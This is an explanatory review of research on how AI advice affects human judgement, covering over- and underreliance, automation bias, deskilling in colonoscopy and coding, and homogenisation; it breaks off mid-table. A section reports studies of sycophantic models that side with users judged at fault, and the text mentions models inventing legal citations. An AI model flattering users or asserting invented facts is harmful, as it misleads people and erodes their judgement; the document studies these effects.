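# Cognitive risks of AI-assisted decision making and how design can reduce them

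## AI decision support and the risks it raises

In AI-assisted decision making, an AI system gives a recommendation or an analysis, and a person makes the final decision and stays responsible for the result. People work this way in medicine, education and business, and increasingly at home, where they can get a general-purpose chatbot's opinion on almost anything. Researchers were studying how such aids affect human judgement long before current AI, at first in factories and cockpits. They worry that people will accept wrong advice, lose skills they no longer practise because they rely on the aid, and make increasingly similar judgements because they consult similar systems.

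### The usual arrangement

In breast screening, a radiologist opens a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) on which a program has already marked a suspicious spot. The program is a classifier, which sorts each input into one of a fixed set of categories, here suspicious or not suspicious. The radiologist inspects the marked spot, reads the rest of the image and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests.

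A tenant might paste a clause from their contract into a chatbot and ask whether the landlord can keep the deposit. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a system that learns from enormous amounts of text to produce text of its own. It replies with several paragraphs that interpret the clause, explain some law and suggest a next step. It may also draft a letter, which the tenant then decides whether to send.

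Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, describe the common pattern as "recommend and defend", in which the system offers a conclusion with reasons and the person starts from there. They split a decision into gathering information, analysing it, choosing and acting, and ask how far a machine has taken over each step. In "recommend and defend", the system has done the analysis and made a provisional choice before the person begins, so someone who nominally decides may in practice only supervise. The paper makes this argument without testing it in an experiment. The argument fits the tenant well but the radiologist less well, because the radiologist still has the whole image to read and the training to read it.

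People use these aids mostly because human expertise is scarce. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but several countries have too few experienced readers to keep this up, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. The work is also monotonous, because radiologists read hundreds of images a week and most are normal. In law, about 32% of adults in England and Wales who have a legal problem get no professional support, often because of cost or because they do not know where to find help, according to the Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services*. For JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026), researchers surveyed 3,287 people across the UK. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 had discussed it with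 a chatbot. Many of these people would realistically get no advice without AI, and any judgement of the risks should take that into account.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Some of the best evidence that such an aid can help comes from Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a system assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and helped them detect suspicious findings. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. AI reduced the reading workload by 44%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*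 (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical diagnosis that covers all three of the trial's reports.

Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and another 1.55 were found before the next screening round (interval cancers). The 80.5% is the share of this total found at screening. Without AI, the figures were 5.0 and 1.76. Most of the gain therefore comes from extra cancers found at screening, and the drop in interval cancers was small enough that it could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers are presumably ones that will be found later in the control group. Others may be cancers that would never have caused harm, but the trial did not measure such overdiagnosis, or deaths. Even so, finding more cancers with far less reading and no more false alarms is a good result.

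However, the trial tested a package as a whole, so its results do not show how often radiologists made mistakes by following the AI's advice. A package can improve average results even if such mistakes happen regularly. Measuring them requires separating decisions where the advice was right from those where it was wrong.

### Four outcomes of advice

AI advice can be right or wrong, and a person can accept or reject it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) measured all four combinations in an online experiment. In it, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Three automotive experts had determined the correct answers beforehand, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. The percentages below are shares of all decisions by the 60 participants who saw only the AI's overall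 verdict, without explanation.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance (50.8%) | Underreliance (24.2%) |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance (14.1%) | Appropriate reliance (10.9%) |

Overreliance is accepting AI output that is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that the term also covers delegating a decision that one should not delegate at all. The table does not include this case. Underreliance is rejecting output that is right. Appropriate reliance is accepting output that is right and rejecting output that is wrong, so a person who accepts everything does not achieve it, however good the AI.

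These participants decided correctly 61.8% of the time, but would have scored 75% had they accepted every verdict unread. Underreliance caused more of their errors than overreliance did, so believing machines too readily is not the only danger. The raw percentages also overstate how well they judged the advice, because right advice was three times as common as wrong. They accepted right advice 68% of the time and wrong advice 56% of the time. This gap of about 12 percentage points reflects weak discrimination, which is the ability to tell right advice from wrong, as distinct from a general readiness to accept it.

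Participants saw the verdict together with the listing, so "accepts" includes people who would have called the car overpriced anyway. Many experiments avoid this problem by asking for the person's own answer before showing the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found that 20 did so.

The table describes only behaviour, which is distinct from trust. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) states that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals when the situation is uncertain and one is vulnerable. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust a system but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because using it takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely more on a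 source they trust less. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, because they found it socially easier to turn to. A survey of how far people trust an AI is therefore weak evidence of what they will do with its advice, and a design that lowers trust may not reduce overreliance.

### From control rooms to chatbots

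The older research began with industrial plants. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a control room where a computer runs the process and a human operator watches, ready to take over. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that includes the hardest ones. Skills decay without use, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may have lost the skills needed to take over. The operator has to step in when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal running. Monitoring is also hard, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens.

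Bainbridge argues that if a company installed a computer because human judgement was not good enough, then a human who must decide whether the computer's decisions are acceptable "has been given an impossible task". Having the computer give advice does not solve everything either, because an operator who follows advice gets no practice in thinking the problem through.

The Swedish screening results suggest that this does not carry over to all AI advice. The radiologists did well working with a system good enough to change the results of screening. Sánchez's explanation is that a mark on an image points to one place, so the reader can easily check it by looking there. An open-ended conclusion in fluent prose is harder to check, because checking it takes much the same reasoning as reaching it. If so, Bainbridge's "impossible task" would be a matter of degree, depending on how hard the advice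 is to verify. Sánchez says that nobody has tested this directly.

Bainbridge was mostly concerned with people who cannot supervise automation well. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley introduced the field's terms for using automation too much or too little. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' benefit. Parasuraman and Riley also define abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this affects the people who work with it.

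In their account, disuse commonly results from false alarms, and designers tend to underestimate how many there will be when the thing to detect is rare. Even with a specificity of 98.5%, as in the Swedish figures, about 15 of every 1,000 healthy women get a false alarm, while screening finds cancer in about six per 1,000. False alarms therefore outnumber true ones by more than two to one. A reader who learns to discount alarms is responding sensibly to experience, but will sometimes dismiss a real cancer.

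Nearly all of this work assumed that advice comes as a signal or a label, such as an alarm, a flagged lesion or a car labeled overpriced. Ibrahim and colleagues describe several ways in which language models break this assumption. Their tasks are often open-ended, and a question about a career or a relationship has no established correct answer. There may be no single moment of decision, because the user and the model go back and forth, and the model's early framing can shape what the user later asks. An answer can also be correct in one sentence and wrong in the next, and the prose is fluent and assured whether the content is true or invented. Ibrahim and colleagues cite lawyers who unknowingly filed a court brief with citations to six nonexistent cases, all generated by a model.

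Partly correct answers fit poorly into the table of four outcomes, as legal advice shows. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), attorneys in immigration, foreclosure and personal injury assessed what chatbots told users and found the advice incomplete, inaccurate or misleading in all three fields. They judged some of it poor even though it described the law accurately, because it left out the dangers that current irregularities in the legal system pose. A client who acts on such an answer has accepted something right and something wrong at once. Ibrahim and colleagues propose asking instead whether the user got what they needed. That is probably the right question for the tenant with the deposit, but the answer may take weeks and will depend on the landlord as much as on the advice.

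Sánchez's review includes only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, in which fifty physicians worked through written cases, some with GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference well within chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why physicians using GPT-4 scored so much lower than the model alone. GPT-4 is now several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which leaves fewer occasions for overreliance, but their conclusions are no easier to check and their remaining errors are likely to look more convincing.

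### Effects on one person and effects across many

Wrong advice immediately harms individual decisions, and researchers often trace this harm to automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence, including one's own. Cognitive offloading is the broader and mostly harmless habit of handing mental work to an external aid, such as a shopping list or a calculator. Prolonged offloading may lead to deskilling, the loss of a skill because an aid now does the work. A beginner who never acquires the skill has a different problem, because they have no earlier ability to recover. In principle, one could observe any of these in a single person by comparing their performance with the aid, without it, and after a year of using it.

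Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of judgements or ideas across a group, so no single person can display it. A hundred tenants may each get a sound reading of their contract from the same chatbot, better than any of them would have managed alone. But if that reading contains a mistake, all hundred will make it, and they cannot discover it by asking each other.

Users can also miss failures that show up only across many cases. Hundreds of US hospitals ran the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Researchers who later tested it on 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez notes that clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge how the model performed across a population.

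Deskilling can spread from individuals to a whole profession. Bainbridge suspected in 1983 that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills. People who cannot do the work unaided can ask colleagues who can, but the profession loses the skill once no such colleagues are left.

Experiments that average over individuals will mostly miss mistakes that many people make on the same cases. Mishra and colleagues' data hint at this pattern. After their statistical model accounted for chance, accuracy varied little between participants but considerably between cars, so the mistakes were concentrated on the same listings. Because the experiment had no group without AI, it cannot show whether this happened because participants shared the same advice or because some cars are hard to price.

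## Why people accept wrong advice

A tenant might ask a chatbot whether their landlord can keep the deposit. After reading the answer, the tenant decides whether to check it, for instance by looking up the rules or ringing an advice line, and then acts on it or overrides it. If the tenant had no opinion beforehand, a wrong answer contradicts nothing they believe. Even if they had one, they may accept the wrong answer because checking seems like more trouble than it is worth.

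### The cost of checking

Ibrahim and colleagues build on earlier models in which people weigh how likely the AI is to be right, how likely they are to be right without it, and what is at stake. Features of the AI model, such as confident wording, mainly change how accurate it seems. The design of the surrounding system, such as a warning or an extra confirmation step, can change both how accurate the AI seems and how people see the stakes. Users' expertise and other traits affect how much they trust their own judgement. People have limited time and mental capacity for weighing all this, so when a task demands more thought than they can give it, they may accept an answer without checking it, even if they don't especially trust the AI.

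A simple inequality makes the trade-off explicit. Checking pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal the mistake, L the loss from acting on it, and c the cost of checking. Suppose a mistake about the deposit would cost the tenant £600 and a check would catch half of all mistakes. If one answer in five is wrong, a check is worth up to £60. If one in fifty is wrong, it is worth £6, and half an hour on hold to an advice line probably costs more than that.

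People who stop checking a system that has nearly always been right may be behaving sensibly. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, cites earlier findings that users often stop examining output critically once they see a system as highly reliable, and that undue trust grows as verification gets harder. Both effects follow from the inequality, since a good record lowers p and difficult verification raises c. But the review also describes the "cognitive miser" hypothesis, which holds that people save mental effort out of habit, whether or not it is worthwhile.

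If people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit, they should check more when more is at stake. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) partly tests this. In one of its studies, 812 people answered questions with or without access to AI advice, and with or without a stake in being accurate. With no stakes, access to advice made people about 16 percentage points less likely to suspend judgement and far more confident, while their share of correct answers fell by about 18 points. Stakes reduced the extra confidence by nearly a quarter but had no detectable effect on the loss of accuracy. People therefore seem to accept advice more from habit than calculation, although the stakes may have been too small. A drop this large implies that much of the advice was wrong, so the result does not show that AI advice lowers accuracy in general.

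In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who used the evidence underlying the AI's advice tended to report relying on the AI less. Those who reported relying on it more did tend to follow its advice more often, but reported reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed it. These are correlations, so sceptical people may have been more likely to use the evidence, or using it may have made them sceptical.

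A decision aid can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Romeo and Conti distinguish errors of commission, where someone acts on a mistaken recommendation, from errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the aid raised no alarm. A radiologist who misses a tumour in an unmarked part of a mammogram may have made an error of omission. Guarding against such errors takes a lot of work, because the radiologist has no particular claim to check and must read the whole image as if the program were not there.

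### Good averages and unreliable cases

Users mostly learn a system's accuracy from experience, as an average over its past answers. But they have to decide whether to accept a particular answer, and a system that is right 97% of the time overall may be much less reliable on that question.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how large this problem is in current models. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The paper also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or sixteen right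 answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure.

Part of that drop is arithmetic, because a single failure in sixteen is enough to fail the whole family. The bigger concern for users is how close the failures lie to the successes. Among the top twelve models, most of the families with any failure had failures on exactly one question, and the model answered the other three correctly on all six tries. Someone who tested the model on those three would see eighteen right answers out of eighteen and reasonably trust it on the fourth.

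People also can't rely on their own sense of difficulty to decide which answers to check, because those that seem hard are often the wrong ones to check. Across 19 types of question, models tended to be less accurate where people were more accurate (a correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. Counting objects was among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for the models.

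The benchmark exaggerates how often this happens in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. Misread images also caused 73% of the wrong answers, and the tenant's question involves no image. The study tested models without users, so any conclusion about how people check answers is an inference. But it does show that a long run of success on similar questions is weaker evidence than it seems.

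### When the AI contradicts the person

Like most researchers who measure appropriate reliance, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, record the person's own answer first, then show the advice and let the person revise. They define two measures, both covering only cases where the advice contradicts the first answer:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person adopted the AI's answer.
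- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and someone who always accepted correct advice and rejected wrong advice would score 1 on both. Someone who accepts all advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who never accepts any scores the reverse.

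In one experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose sixteen reviews so that it was right on only half. Participants who saw its verdict without an explanation adopted correct advice 29.6% of the time and kept their own correct answers 71.9% of the time.

In the study by Schemmer and colleagues, people mostly stuck to their first answer whether the AI's advice was right or wrong. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer 71.9% of the time and switched 28.1% of the time. They switched almost exactly as often when the advice was right. Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree, which seems too generous. People also had little basis for judging the advice, since their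 first answers were right only 55.5% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. After the advice, they were right 53.9% of the time.

### A hundred cases

A worked example shows how such rates affect overall accuracy. Suppose a person working alone gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, the AI gets 80 right, and their errors are independent, meaning that the person is equally likely to err whether the AI is right or wrong. Multiplying the probabilities gives four groups.

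| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 56 | 14 |
| Person wrong | 24 | 6 |

The person and the AI agree in 62 cases, so the person has no reason to change those answers. Of these, 56 are right and six are wrong, and nobody notices the errors. The rest of the score depends on the 38 cases where they disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) estimated from ten datasets that people adopt the AI's right answer 34% of the time and keep their own right answer 80% of the time. At those rates, people would gain about 8 of the 24 cases that only the AI got right and keep about 11 of the 14 that only they got right. The total would be 56 + 8.2 + 11.2, or about 75 right answers.

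The advice raised the score from 70 to 75. But the AI alone would have scored 80, and a person who could always tell whether their own answer or the AI's was right would have scored 94.

Suppose next that people cannot tell right advice from wrong, and switch at the same rate s whenever the advice contradicts them. Their score is 56 + 24s + 14(1 − s), or 70 + 10s, which rises from 70 if they never switch to 80 if they always do. With a stronger AI, they therefore do best by always following its advice, in which case they contribute nothing. People who switch at the rates above can discriminate somewhat, since they give in to right advice 34% of the time and to wrong advice 20% of the time. They get about two and a half more right answers than they would by switching equally often at random.

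To perform as well as the AI while resisting wrong advice 80% of the time, people would have to adopt right advice in 53% of the cases where it contradicts their own judgment.

### How human–AI pairs have performed

Experiments on human–AI pairs have often had the same result as the example. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations. Pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

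The average combines two opposite results. Human-AI pairs did better than either partner alone when the person was the stronger partner (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). One set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks produced both outcomes. On classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%.

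Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. This is plausible, and the 90% on birds is hard to explain otherwise. But much the same split can appear even if people's ability to tell good advice from bad never changes. At the example's rates of 34% and 80%, a person who scores 70% alone would score about 70.5% with an AI that scores 60%, slightly better than either alone. With an AI that scores 95%, the pair would score about 79%, 16 points below the AI alone, because the same reluctance to switch loses more correct answers when the AI is better.

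Most of these experiments tested classifiers that are now outdated. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers and extract the data. Its October 2026 release covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. Pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The latter interval overlaps with the one from the earlier analysis, so this doesn't prove that pairs have become worse. The comparison with the better partner relies on only 171 results, because most researchers didn't measure the AI alone. Results vary widely between experiments, and the team checked the agents' work on only thirty papers at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, so it lags behind the newest models.

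People working with a strong AI can do worse than the AI alone because they accept errors they would have avoided by themselves, or because they reject its correct answers. These meta-analyses do not separate the two causes.

### Confident wording and human manner

A chatbot gives arguments for its advice, which can make it more persuasive than a classifier that only marks a spot. Ibrahim and colleagues describe how language models imitate expertise through citations, orderly structure and assertive phrasing, and companionship through follow-up questions and expressions of empathy. Readers may take this polish as a sign of accuracy. It then lowers their estimate of p in the inequality without necessarily lowering p itself. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier work in which people who received long written explanations tended to believe plausible ones without closely checking their accuracy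 or logic.

Users might check an answer that expresses doubt, but models differ greatly in how often they express it. Kelly and colleagues had another model label the wrong answers in their benchmark. By its labels, Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives in 39% of the failures it examined, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. A second labelling model gave lower figures but ranked the companies in the same order. A user who is used to one company's model flagging its doubtful answers may therefore put too much trust in unhedged answers from another's. Even frequent hedging may not help users much, since a model might hedge just as often when it is right. The researchers did not label right answers, so their results don't show whether this happens.

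The evidence that a human-like manner leads people to accept wrong advice is weaker than commonly believed. In the best test, which comes from research on sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user), a warm tone had no detectable effect on what people concluded.

### Advice that agrees with the user

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that eleven AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did, on average. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the writer in all of these posts, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them. The models included GPT-4o and others of its time, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

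The experiments that followed tested how such agreement affects people, and that effect depends less on the model's age. In two of them, 1,605 participants each imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum, as the person readers had judged to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or sided with the readers, and then rated themselves on seven-point scales. Those who read the affirming reply felt more in the right than the others, by 2.07 points in one experiment and 1.55 in the other. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things, by 1.34 and 1.04 points.

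In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. For some, the researchers made the chatbot sycophantic about as often as commercial models are, and for the rest they made it non-sycophantic. The effects were smaller but in the same direction. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were 1.03 points more convinced that they were right and 0.49 points less willing to make amends than those who talked to the non-sycophantic one.

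One of the imagined-conflict experiments also compared warm, informal replies with neutral, machine-like ones. The other told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Neither the tone nor the stated author significantly affected how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so a label saying "written by AI" would probably not protect people from flattery. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often, and they may have swayed users by giving them less reason to consider that person's side.

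In a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, users trusted the sycophantic model more, were more inclined to return to it, and rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, even though its advice misled them. Developers who train models on user ratings may therefore reward sycophancy without intending to.

These experiments have limits. Both groups received advice, so the critical replies may account for part of the gap by making people humbler than they would have been without advice. Participants reported their intentions right after reading or chatting, and nobody followed up to see who apologised. No outside panel had judged the conflicts in the live chats, so some of those participants may have been in the right.

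Sycophancy complicates the account so far because it removes the disagreement that might have prompted a person to check the advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people who agree with an AI's conclusion scrutinise its reasoning less. Schemmer and colleagues' measures cannot detect this problem because they exclude every case in which the advice matches the person's first answer.

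Suppose that, in the hundred cases, the AI gives way to the person in half of the 38 disagreements, chosen at random. Twelve cases that the AI would have got right become shared errors, and seven of its errors disappear because the person was right. The two now agree in 81 cases instead of 62, which must feel reassuring, but they are both wrong in 18 cases instead of six. If the person switches answers at the same rates as before, their score falls from about 75 to 73. The best possible score, for someone who always picks the right answer when the two disagree, falls from 94 to 82. The person cannot recover those 12 points by weighing disagreements more carefully, because the AI no longer disagrees with them in those cases.

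### Is overreliance the typical error?

In the original hundred cases, people lose about three right answers by accepting wrong advice and about sixteen by rejecting right advice, so "overreliance" poorly describes the usual error.

Other evidence shows people holding on to their own views. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products. Each then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI-generated portfolio and could revise their own. About 81% did. Of those, 95% moved towards the recommendation, but on average only about half of the way. Overall, 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to the final portfolios. Participants who wrongly believed that their own portfolio was clearly better moved less towards the AI's, as one would expect if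 people overrate their own judgement.

The same result also shows that an arbitrary recommendation can influence people even when they keep most of their own opinion. Each person saw a randomly assigned portfolio, which changed how much risk they took but made no detectable difference to their return per unit of risk. Pension choices have no single right answer, so neither accepting nor rejecting the recommendation was an error.

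The experiments may also make people look more stubborn than they are in daily life, because someone who has just committed to an answer has a reason to defend it. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, where people saw the advice from the start, they overrode wrong advice only about 40% of the time. That is far below the 80% in the example, though the two figures are not directly comparable because the 80% covers only people who had already found the right answer. A tenant who asks a chatbot about a deposit is often more like the car buyers, with no first answer to defend. The participants are also mostly unrepresentative of professionals, since 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

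People who have their own opinion probably reject right advice more often than they accept wrong advice, but for people who have none, accepting wrong advice is probably the more natural error. A general warning to distrust AI would help the second group but harm the first.

As models improve, people have fewer chances to give up a right answer for wrong advice. If the AI is right in 95 of 100 cases and the person in 70, wrong advice contradicts a right answer only three or four times, so any count of errors will show few cases of overreliance. But a person who has learned from that record to accept everything will accept all five of the AI's mistakes.

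## How people lose skills or fail to acquire them

A person who accepts every answer an AI gives stops practising working out answers themselves. After months of this, they may do worse without the AI than they used to and become worse at noticing its mistakes.

Most studies of AI at work cannot detect such a loss, because they measure what people produce while the AI is switched on. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates that output from unassisted capability, meaning what a person can do once the tool is gone. If K₀ is a person's unassisted capability at the start and K₁ is the same thing after a period of use, the change is

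ΔK = K₁ − K₀

People can produce more while their knowledge stays the same or declines. Psychologists distinguished performance from learning long before chatbots existed, and found that people often learn more from practice that feels harder. An assistant that makes a task easier may therefore reduce how much its user learns from doing it.

AI could weaken unaided performance in three ways, and each requires different evidence. An experienced worker may lose a skill through disuse. To show this, researchers need to measure unaided work before the AI is introduced and again after long use, and ideally compare the results with those of similar workers who never had the AI. A novice may never build the skill. Novices can improve with AI and still learn less than they would have alone, so researchers need to compare them with people who learned without it. Finally, someone may still have the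 ability but give up sooner when no help is available. A test score cannot distinguish this from lost ability, so researchers also need to record whether people tried.

### Decay through disuse

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems now mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

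The centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months after the introduction with those done in the three months before it. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction because the doctors were still getting used to the system.

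Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop was six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for the patients' sex and age group hardly changed the estimate.

However, other changes that winter could also have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, up from 795 in the first. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the researcher Venet Osmani suggests that a busier schedule or tiredness could have lowered detection. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial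 Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out, which would have shown whether the doctors were hurrying. The researchers also did not know why 37% of the patients had come for the examination, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

The examinations with AI add to these doubts. In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier, although the difference could be due to chance. In randomised trials, AI typically raises the rate by about eight percentage points. If AI had eroded only the doctors' unaided skill, one would expect their rate with AI to be higher than the earlier 28.4%. Different patients or a fuller schedule could lower the rates both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues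 suggest instead that the trials overstated the benefit of AI, because exposure to it had already made the doctors in the control groups worse. This is possible, but AI would have to make very experienced doctors much worse within weeks.

Osmani also doubts that such doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI reduced eye movements during colonoscopy, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Doctors who have learned to wait for the AI to mark something may search less actively on days without it. Such a change in attention could develop quickly, and would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

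Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after a period of using AI. Over 5,013 examinations, they measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for differences between patients, the rate after removal was not detectably different from the rate before AI. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate changed little, from 28.3% before AI to 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The researchers had expected the gains from AI to last, but they found no lasting gain or loss.

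This result is less reassuring than it looks. AI did not improve the experienced doctors' detection even while it was on, so they may have paid it little attention and had little to lose. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also note that when researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days. Both studies are consistent with an effect that fades after doctors stop using AI.

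In a review published after both studies, Sánchez found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish one. The researchers who ran that study, replying to letters in the same journal, call it hypothesis-generating. That seems right, because the study gives good reason to run a proper trial but does not establish that AI makes experts worse.

A clearer case of skill decay comes from accounting and involves no AI. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2018) describes a company that stopped using software that had automated its accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. The accountants discovered how much of the work they had forgotten how to do only after the software was gone, and they had to relearn it. This is a single case without before-and-after tests, so it cannot show how common such losses are. It does show that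 they can stay hidden, because the company had no reason to check whether its accountants could work without the software while it was still running.

### Skills that never form

Researchers can study failure to learn a skill more easily than loss of one, because they can teach people something new and randomly decide who gets AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, did this with 52 software developers who had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use a GPT-4o chatbot that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

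The group with AI learned less, averaging 50% on the quiz compared with 67% for the other group (InfoQ, 2026), a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group was about two minutes faster, which could be due to chance, but everyone in it finished both tasks, while four people in the other group did not.

Anthropic describes the participants in its study by Shen and Tamkin as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for seven years or more. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. Even experienced workers are beginners with an unfamiliar tool, so this kind of loss is not limited to students and trainees.

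The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which means finding and diagnosing errors in code. Developers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. Shen and Tamkin think the developers learned by doing this.

The researchers also watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted the participants by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Time |
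|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
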